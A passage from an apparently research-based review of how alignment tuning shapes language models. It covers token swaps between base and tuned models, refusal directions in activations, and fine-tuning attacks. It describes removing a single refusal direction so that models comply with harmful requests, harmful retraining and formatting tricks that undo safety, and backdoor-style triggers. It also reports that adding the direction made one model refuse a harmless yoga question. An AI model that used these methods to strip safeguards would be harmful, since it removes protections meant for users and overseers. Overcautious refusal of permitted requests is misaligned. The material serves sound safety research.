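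Giving the base model many attempts tests this more directly. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of their 120 problems each model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the base model solved as many problems as the tuned model, which suggests that training mainly made correct solutions more frequent. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. The mixture did better than the tuned model, and the difference was probably not due to chance. This suggests that the tuned model's choices are useful even on problems it rarely solves itself. The mixture's lead over the base model was less certain.

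The word "selects" can also make the task sound easier than it is. If training only made the base model's probable responses more probable, favouring those responses during sampling should have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole response to the fourth power before sampling. On an easier maths test, it recovered about 18% of this model's gain from training. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling.

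They also found that the base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where the two models would diverge most, but choosing the right token there was harder. After an "Alright" opening, using the base model's first choice at the disagreement positions gave an accuracy of only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the tuned model's. Training had therefore added a better way of choosing, even if each option was already available. This fits a version of the small-change claim in which a few decisions account for the improvement, but it does not mean that making those decisions well is simple.

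Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*. They had a base model with 0.6 billion parameters generate text, but used a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters for about 8% of the tokens. This recovered most of the larger model's performance. Words about planning a solution made up 14% of the tokens on which the models disagreed most, compared with 2% of all tokens. But the larger model had learned more before it was tuned, so this experiment can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

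### Finding the tokens that change an outcome

A large divergence suggests that a position may be decision-critical, but does not prove it. In the responses that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Some of them may have been essential and others useless, and the overall accuracy does not show which.

A training experiment by the Qwen Pilot team is also a reason for caution. Average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when training gave more weight to tokens whose predictions were changing quickly, and to 44.9% when it gave more weight to tokens whose predictions were changing slowly. If only high-divergence tokens mattered, we would not expect the second weighting to help.

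To find out whether a particular token matters, researchers can write alternative endings from that point. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for doing this with a single model. They first had GPT-3.5 write a response. At each position, they took every reasonably probable next token, had the model continue from it many times, and recorded the final answers. For each position $t$, this gives a distribution over answers:

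$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when the next token is $w$. A forking token is one where $o_t$ suddenly changes, or where an alternative token would lead to a very different set of answers. In the invented refusal example, the method would find a fork at the first token, because "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and "Sure" never does. It would find no others and would not need the second model.

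The 2024 study tested seven tasks and found forks in many responses. For one question about films, GPT-3.5 was most likely to give the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token of its reasoning. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara instead. Some forks were at ordinary tokens, such as punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

Measuring uncertainty in the next token takes much less compute than sampling all these endings, but it is less reliable. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a model was uncertain between "company" and "company's", and only sampling the alternative endings could show that the choice made no real difference to what followed.

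The full method can take millions of tokens for a single response, and small samples can make forks appear where there are none. Suppose half of all continuations from some position end in answer A. With 20 samples, the measured share will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and with 200 by about 3.5. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) took up to 1,000 samples per token and found that most of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens disappeared. The distribution of answers stayed steady or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sharp changes at a few forks.

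They used this pattern to reduce the computation needed. Their software first estimates where the sharp changes are, then combines samples from neighbouring positions between them. This made the analysis about four times as efficient without making it less accurate at locating forks, although it gave no advantage at the largest ones. They tested it only on multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. Applying it to the positions where the Qwen Pilot team swapped tokens could show which of the 38 tokens in a response changed the answer.

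### No equivalent test for refusals

The maths results show that a few tokens can account for an important effect of tuning, but not how many tokens account for the safety effects of a typical assistant's training. Nobody appears to have published a comparable two-way swap for refusals or other safety behaviour.

The closest experiments to a token swap give the model a fixed opening. Qi and colleagues gave base models refusal phrases, which resembles a forward swap, and gave tuned models harmful openings, which resembles a reverse swap. In both cases, they chose the words and put them at the start, whereas a real swap would use each model's predictions to decide where to intervene and what to write.

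Wang and colleagues raised Olmo 3's rate of harmful responses to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4% by changing only the punctuation and spacing around "Okay" in their reasoning opening. They also mention nudging, an existing method in which a tuned model supplies tokens where a base model is uncertain, but its purpose is to make the base model follow instructions. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) sketches a way to find the token at which a response to a request for a joke turned toxic. The method would trace one model's output, without swapping tokens with its base model.

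Swaps on refusals might well give different results from swaps on maths problems. A long calculation can go wrong at many points, and accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps. A refusal may depend on one token near the start, as in the invented example, or on an assessment further into the response, as in the models that Ma and colleagues trained. A test on refusals would also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to detect a mixture that refuses everything.

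## Inside the model: refusal directions and probes

Researchers can change the numbers a model computes from a text instead of swapping tokens in the text itself. This can show what a refusal depends on before any word of it appears. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in these numbers controls refusal in 13 tuned models. Their experiments also produced a real pair of models that make nearly the same predictions on harmless text but respond in opposite ways to harmful requests.

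### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and keeps 3,584 numbers for each token.

We can picture a list of 3,584 numbers as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers, and an activation can lie far along it or not at all. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree:

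$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.1 may be higher than expected by chance.

A common kind of probe (a simple classifier for activations) calculates the probability of some outcome, such as a refusal, from an activation $h$:

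$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples with known outcomes. If the probe then predicts new examples well, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

Suppose a tiny model had only two activations, $a$ and $c$. $a$ is 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, while $c$ is 1 if the request is in French and 0 if it is in English. The model refuses whenever $a$ is above 0.5. A probe could read the language from $c$ without error. If most of the harmful requests in the test were in French, a probe on $c$ would also predict refusals quite well. But changing $c$ would never change whether the model refuses, because refusal depends only on $a$.

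Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations along it and checking whether the model behaves differently. They can remove the direction, which sets the activations' component along it to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, or they can add more of it.

Moral content is an example of information that probes can read easily but refusals hardly use. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined OLMo 3 at 25 points in its training, and a probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every one. Reblitz-Richardson also took 42 pairs of matched requests, copied parts of the activations from one request to the other, and measured how much of the difference in refusal carried over. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the dimensions that represented moral content. Within those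 dimensions, a single direction for harm accounted for nearly all of the influence. The model's moral judgements depended on much more of the moral content. These results come from one model, though, and a similar but less thorough test suggested that refusals in Llama 3.1 8B do draw on broader moral content.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied tuned models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they looked for a refusal direction by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, then tested it by intervention.

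The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they mostly complied. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate, for instance, fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its responses that an automatic judge considered safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide this information because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

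The intervention did more than block certain words. Without the direction, Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, but it no longer used the sentence to refuse. The researchers had also excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search because a direction found there might only have made a word such as "I" less probable.

In some models, removing the direction left part of the safe behaviour in place. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 70B gave harmful responses 62.9% of the time without written instructions, but only 4.4% of the time with its standard instructions to be safe and respectful. Instructions made little difference for Qwen 7B, even the ones written for Llama 2. So Llama 2 seems to have had a way of following safety instructions that did not depend on this direction.

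### Near-agreement on harmless requests

Removing the refusal direction from a model produces a real counterpart to the invented pair with 99.7% agreement. The original and modified models respond differently to almost every harmful request, but their predictions on harmless ones are very similar.

Some of this similarity comes from how Arditi and colleagues selected the direction. For each model, they removed many candidate directions, one at a time, while the model processed 32 harmless prompts. They kept only candidates whose removal changed the distribution over the answer's first token by an average KL divergence of less than 0.1 nats. From those that passed this and the other tests, they chose the one whose removal made refusals least likely. Removing the chosen directions produced divergences ranging from 0.014 nats for Qwen 14B to 0.092 nats for Llama 2 13B.

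Because of this rule, the results show only that each of the 13 models had at least one direction that controlled refusal and left harmless answers alone, not that everything that controls refusal does so. One such direction is enough for a counterexample.

A limit of 0.1 nats is also fairly loose for a single token, since by Pinsker's inequality it allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.22. The rule covered only the first token, so the rest of the answer provides a separate check. The researchers had each unaltered model answer 100 harmless requests, then measured both versions' average loss on those answers, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each token. For Llama 3 8B, removing the direction raised this loss from 0.195 to 0.213 nats, so a typical token became about 2% less probable. Across the 13 models, the rise ranged from 0.003 to 0.068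 nats per token.

A single token's probability could change far more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. After the removal, Llama 3 8B's average log-odds of beginning a response to a harmful request with its usual refusal token were −9.7, a probability of about 0.00006. If the unaltered model gave that token a probability of 0.95, the token would contribute about 9.2 nats to the divergence, more than 140 times the 0.064 nats that the researchers measured at the same position on harmless prompts.

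Many of the harmless answers were identical. In one pair that differed, both versions summarised an eyewear company's history in one sentence, but one ended with the number of customers and the other with the company's valuation.

The altered models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths also barely changed, falling by less than 1% on average. But every altered model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, whereas the altered one suggested reasons for a cover-up. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method to find directions that cut the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA by 40% on average.

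Both versions come from a tuned model, so the comparison does not show how much alignment tuning had changed the model. But it does show that two real models can nearly agree on ordinary text and still behave differently on harmful requests.

### Whether tuning creates the mechanism

It would be hard to describe tuning as selecting from what a base model can already do if tuning built the refusal mechanism from nothing. Arditi and colleagues checked four base models and found the refusal direction of the corresponding tuned model in their activations. Much as in the tuned models, it was strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones. They assumed that base models don't refuse, so they concluded that tuning puts an existing representation to a new use.

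Some base models already refuse harmful requests. When given 100 harmful requests formatted as a conversation with an assistant, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, while their tuned versions refused 90%. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the tuned version raised the base models' refusal rates above 88%. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) interpret findings of this kind as evidence that tuning amplifies existing mechanisms.

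However, the base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot replies in their pretraining data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both appeared after ChatGPT, when its replies had already spread across the web. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a forum post on the internal effects of tuning, describes an experiment with the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The researchers replaced the base model's layers one by one with the tuned model's and asked the mixture who had trained it. At first it answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI", and it named Google only after they had replaced 20 to 25 layers. They suspect that the tuned layers represented the idea of being a chatbot and that the remaining base layers linked this idea to the chatbot that appeared most often in the pretraining data.

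LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, yet the base model refused about half of the requests, so copied chatbot replies can't explain every refusal by a base model. But its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its tuned version were long and moralising. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing, which suggests that tuning changed the mechanism more in this case. All these rates come from matching common refusal phrases. The conversation format probably matters a great deal, because an assistant declining a harmful request is a plausible continuation of a conversation.

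Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for reuse. These networks represent each activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable topics or concepts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models, each with a dictionary of 65,536 features, and applied them to the tuned versions. The dictionaries described the tuned models' activations only 7% to 9% less well. But where the activations of a base model and its tuned version differed noticeably, the two shared only a tenth to a half of their active features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

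They tested this on refusals in Gemma 2 2B by building an approximate refusal direction from 64 features in the base model's dictionary. When they chose the features that responded most to harmful requests in the tuned model, removing the resulting direction lowered the share of safe responses from about 100% to 10%, as removing the actual refusal direction did. When they chose the features by the base model's responses instead, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features. If this is right, the base model already had the features used for refusal, and tuning changed which ones respond to harmful requests.

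A base model's dictionary can approximate the refusal direction, but this is fairly weak evidence of reuse. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, and a dictionary of 65,536 directions in a space of that size could also roughly approximate many new directions. The approximation was also rough, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real refusal direction.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* used a single dictionary for the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. At first, thousands of features seemed to exist only in the tuned model. Most were actually present in both models at different strengths, and the method had made them look exclusive to one. After a correction, some tuned-only features remained, including several that respond to harmful content or stereotypes and seem to trigger refusals.

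In OLMo 3, tuning appears to have built most of the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the tuned model's refusal direction and its nearest counterpart in the base model. That is about twice what a matched comparison would produce by chance, but far below the 1 that identical directions would give. The similarity did not rise over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining. But the dimensions that represent moral content formed during pretraining and changed only moderately in tuning.

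Yet the base model Olmo 3 7B refused more than half of the unsafe requests that Wang and colleagues gave it. A base model can therefore refuse often without using the mechanism its tuned version uses. Counting refusals before and after tuning does not show whether tuning reused the base model's mechanism. The answer seems to differ between model families.

### Several directions, one control

The phrase "single direction" is also too simple. Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for directions with the desired effects and found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of every combination

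$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which the $b_i$ are perpendicular directions and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. Every direction in such a cone controls refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one in an early layer may change how strongly another appears in a later one. The researchers therefore looked for directions that didn't change when they removed the others, and found several in the same model. Removing just one of these independent directions can stop refusals, possibly because each is necessary, like switches wired in series, where opening any one breaks the circuit.

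Joad and colleagues asked whether all refusals use the same direction. They collected 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including requests for help with crimes, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between any two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and in most cases the model ended up refusing almost everything. The style of refusal differed, with one direction producing remarks about not being human, another short expressions of confusion, and others warnings about safety or the law.

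Removing the directions separated the kinds more clearly. The table shows what share of a mixed set of previously refused requests the models stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Help with crimes | 14.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% |
| Missing information | 0.0% | 17.6% | 1.3% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

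The figures for individual kinds are much lower than the near-total loss of refusals in the 2024 experiments, probably partly because the mixed set includes refusals that have little to do with harm. But one direction drawn from all 11 kinds still stopped most refusals, which suggests that the kinds share a large component and that each also has a smaller one of its own.

Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. Joad and colleagues cite Zhao and others (2025), who found directions related to harmlessness in earlier layers and at the end of the user's request, before the position where the model commits to a response. They also cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who distinguished a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that whether a refusal reaches the output can also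 depend on a further direction linked to the model's persona.

### A small control over a large effect

These results are some of the best support for the small-change claim. A refusal direction is a few thousand numbers in a model with billions of parameters, and removing it undoes most of safety tuning's effect on refusals. The more recent work suggests that the mechanism is less simple, but that it still has a shared component that one intervention can largely remove.

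However, a short description of how to turn refusal off leaves out what tuning had to teach the model. Adding the direction made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga, so the direction alone does not determine which requests a model should refuse. That depends on the earlier processing that makes the direction strong for a request about weapons and weak for one about exercise. Some of this processing comes from pretraining, but a full account of what tuning added would have to include any connections it made or strengthened.

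Much behaviour can depend on a simple mechanism. In Llama 3 8B, one direction made the difference between refusing 95% of harmful requests and refusing 1%. That is a change in whether the model refuses, not only in its style. The experiments by Joad and colleagues separate the two quite well, since changing which direction they added altered the wording of a refusal but hardly altered how often the model refused. Arditi and colleagues take their own result as a sign that safety tuning is brittle. That result and the removal of refusals by further training both support the fragility claim, but a behaviour that is easy to remove can still be important.

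### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

In Llama 2 Chat, the opening words "I cannot" signal a refusal. Reasoning models usually begin by thinking through the request, so their first word reveals much less about the outcome. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether the outcome can already be predicted from the activations at that point. They trained a probe on the final-layer activations of four open reasoning models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, at the first token of the reasoning.

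The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 whether the final answer would be a refusal. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only the word itself scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on harmful and harmless requests combined. The signal was weak while the models processed most of the request, then rose sharply at the end.

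Two models could therefore write the same first word while their activations predicted opposite outcomes. Ri and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether tuning added this information. The probe might also be detecting features of the request that only correlate with refusals, like the French in the two-number example.

A separate experiment suggests that the outcome is largely settled early. The researchers kept the first 20% of a model's reasoning and sampled eight final answers from there. They measured how much the answers varied between refusing and complying, and the models scored below 0.2 on a scale where eight coin tosses would average 0.875. Passages where the reasoning seemed to reverse direction mostly came when the outcome was already fixed. When the researchers turned reasoning off, 70% to 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome, depending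 on the model and the type of request.

This makes the early part of a reasoning model's response more important for safety than its length suggests. It is a weaker result than the claim about the first few tokens, because a fifth of a long chain of reasoning can be hundreds of tokens. The decision may also be detectable in the activations well before it appears in the text.

### Traces of narrow tuning on unrelated text

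Training a model on a narrow subject can change its activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained 20 of these on documents containing false facts, for example about baking. Other researchers trained the rest, including some on risky financial advice and one that learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers alone.

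The method compares each model with its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Minder and colleagues translated these averages into related words, which included "Culinary" for the baking model. They also added the averages back into the tuned model while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

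To measure how informative the traces were, the researchers gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send five test prompts to each model. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 test prompts but no traces. So even a fairly long series of conversations with a model can miss a change that its activations reveal on unrelated text.

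The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking-related words whatever the text. Cancelling the trace slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of the three models tested for this. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training.

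The same method detected little or no trace of ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, so the 91% figure doesn't show that alignment tuning must leave an obvious mark somewhere inside the model. For such broad training, activations on random web text may be nearly as uninformative as next-token predictions, and researchers would have to examine both on the kinds of request where they expect the behaviour to differ.

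## How little it takes to add or remove tuned behaviour

The fragility claim is about what happens to a tuned behaviour when training continues. A fine-tuning attack removes a model's safety behaviour by training it further on a small dataset. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses on their 330 test instructions rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

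Retraining changed Llama 2 Chat's predictions most at the first few tokens of a response, because the original model assigned very low probability to the start of a harmful answer. Once a harmful answer had begun, the original model predicted the rest much more accurately.

Training on harmless data had a similar but milder effect. When the researchers trained the model to summarise conversations, the share of harmful responses reached 22.1% within ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suspect that the opening words of responses were again responsible. The model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. Training the model to drop those phrases may also have disturbed its refusals, which start at the same positions.

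### Restraining the first five tokens

If most of the damage occurs at the opening, protecting the opening should prevent it. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the training push at each position $t$ by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\beta_t}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to the training token, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the restraint is. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. When a token is ten times as probable as before, the weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2, but 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. The researchers used larger values of $\beta_t$ for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

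The table shows the results of two separate kinds of training on Llama 2 Chat. Before either, 1.5% of the model's responses were harmful and it solved 25.5% of maths problems.

| Restraint | Harmful responses after harmful training | Maths problems solved after maths training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak at every token | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong at the first five tokens, weak afterwards | 4.6% | 37.4% |
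| Strong at every token | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Restraining five tokens preserved nearly all the refusals, and the model still made about three-quarters of the usual progress in maths. The result also depended on a gentle start to training, which did not help on its own. Without a gentle start, the share of harmful responses reached 29.1%, because the weight starts at 1 and the earliest steps can do damage before it falls.

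This is stronger evidence for the first-tokens claim than a divergence curve, because changing how training treated the opening changed the model's behaviour. But the test let the model write its own opening, and the restraint left later tokens fairly free to change, so the model might have become less safe after a harmful opening without this test detecting it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also mentions a later attack that bypasses defences acting only on the first tokens. And the restraint only works if whoever trains the model uses it, so it could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers but would not stop an attacker who has the parameters.

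### Depth and durability

A behaviour can be widespread and still depend on one weak point, so losing it in six steps does not show that it was shallow.

The model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings is a real example of this. It diverged from the base model deep into a harmful answer, yet after harmful retraining it still gave harmful responses 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary model. Under an attack that ties harmful behaviour to a secret phrase, the rates were 80.0% for the recovery-trained model and 90.9% for the ordinary one. The difference was much larger with harmless data. Training on conversation summaries raised the recovery-trained model's rate to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary model in the same tests. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same number of ordinary refusals, so some of this protection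 may have come from the extra safety examples rather than from depth.

The safety changes in ordinary Llama 2 Chat were concentrated in the opening of its responses, and the model kept its refusals under the restrained training, which left that opening alone. So in these experiments, a deeper change was neither sufficient nor necessary for durable safety.

### Why further training undoes tuning

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the proposed explanations for this loss into those that focus on the model and those that focus on the new data.

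One model-centred explanation is that tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data and $D_2$ the tuning data, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses each. If $l$ is the amount of new data as a fraction of the tuning data, their theorem says that

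$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the tuning data, the model's fit to the tuning data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further. The theorem assumes that the model has learned all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It also isn't specific to safety, and would apply to anything a model learned from a small dataset.

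The variety of the tuning data may matter as well as the amount. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a "rebound force" that pulls a tuned model back. In a simplified version, its strength depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens that lead to aligned responses. At the first token, this sum would be 1 if every safe response began with the same word, and 0.1 if ten opening words were equally common. In experiments with four sets of refusals, ranging from a fixed template to varied styles, the models started out equally safe, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster. By this account, the uniform refusals of Llama 2 Chat would be unusually easy to remove.

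In the same paper, models that had learned to misbehave returned to normal within a few steps of training on benign responses, so rapid reversal is not unique to safety tuning.

A third explanation concerns where safety lies among the model's parameters. Suppose it is sensitive to changes in only a few directions out of billions. A random update would almost entirely miss those directions, so training on an unrelated subject ought to be harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training updates are not random and that the path of training curves. Even if the path starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions, it can bend towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in those directions grows at least with the square of training time $t$, and the damage grows with the square of that distance:

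$$\text{distance} \propto t^2, \qquad \text{damage} \propto (t^2)^2 = t^4$$

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by at least 16, though only early in training. In tests on two small models, datasets that caused larger changes in the sensitive directions usually did more harm. This pattern held when the researchers trained all the parameters, but it was not clear when they trained only a small added set. They didn't compute the curvature because it would have taken too much computing power, so the tests support the theory only indirectly.

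The new data do affect how much safety a model loses. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training until it produced no harmful responses on the test set, then retrained it on 100 ordinary requests and answers. Retraining raised the share of harmful responses to 85.7% when the safety training had used 256 examples, and to 59.6% when it had used about 10,000. For the model given 256 safety examples, choosing the ordinary examples that conflicted least with safety, according to one measure, lowered the rate from 83% to 54%. Conflict between the two kinds of training therefore makes the loss worse but can't explain all of it.

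The method of retraining mattered more, so how easily a behaviour can be undone depends on the method as well as the behaviour. When Guo and colleagues trained only a small added set of parameters on the same 100 examples, the rate for the first model was 24.5%, compared with 85.7% after full retraining. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 58.8%. Full retraining on 100 examples also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66% to 52%, so it damaged more than refusals.

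### Hidden or erased

Guo and colleagues argue that retraining leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but disrupts how that recognition leads to refusal. They converted the activations at each layer into word predictions. In the retrained model, refusal words still became more probable in the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer became even more probable.

In another test, they copied the final layer's activations at the first position of the response from the original model into the retrained one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. Such a high figure is to be expected, because only the output step comes after the final layer, so the copied activations contain nearly everything that determines the prediction.

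Refusals also came back quickly. After retraining on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples reduced the share of harmful responses to zero, and after retraining on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the response with an apology lowered the share of harmful responses from 85.7% to 34.85% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the other. But an apology also makes an untuned Llama 2 much safer, so these drops do not show that anything from the tuning survived.

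A better test is whether a model learns a behaviour faster the second time, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports one. The researchers trained models, reversed that training, chose versions of each model that scored close to the original baseline, and then repeated the first training. Models that had originally trained for longer relearned faster. This was true for safety, misbehaviour, and writing positive or negative film reviews. The earlier training had left a trace, even though the models seemed to behave much as they had before it.

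### Other skills can disappear as quickly

If safety were the only tuned behaviour this easy to lose, its fragility might help show what safety tuning is. Guo and colleagues do find that safety is more fragile than other skills. They tuned the same two models on science questions or news articles, then retrained them on 100 ordinary examples.

| Test and model | Before tuning | After tuning | After retraining |
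|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen2.5 7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

These losses are much smaller than the rise in harmful responses, but the extra tuning had added very little that retraining could remove. In three of the four cases, the model ended up with a lower score than it had before the tuning, and only Qwen's knowledge of the news kept most of its gain. The comparison mainly shows that the models' existing abilities are robust, not whether newly tuned skills are.

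An experiment with invented facts gives clearer evidence. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they began teaching it facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

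To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% early in the retraining and was still 96% at the end. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have retained them. In a separate experiment, the safety score of Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 100% to 0% after an attack and returned to about 99% after training on ten refusals.

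Access to a person's birthday, which is a fact rather than a matter of style, disappeared about as abruptly as a refusal does. How quickly a behaviour is lost therefore can't show that it was superficial.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a model can even recover forgotten facts without further training on them. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones that resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

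They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the model's representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift hid the facts but largely preserved the differences between them, and subtracting it prevented the collapse. The slow decline came from separate changes to the representations of individual facts, which did erase information. Refusals may not work in the same way, but how easily ten examples restore them looks more like recovery from a shared shift than like relearning lost information.

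### Measuring tuning by the length of a program

Adding a behaviour can also take very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure examples, parameters and prompts on one scale, the length of the computer program that would contain them.

Let $T$ be a task, such as solving school maths problems, with a rule for scoring answers. Let $\delta$ be the score to reach and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the model:

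$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

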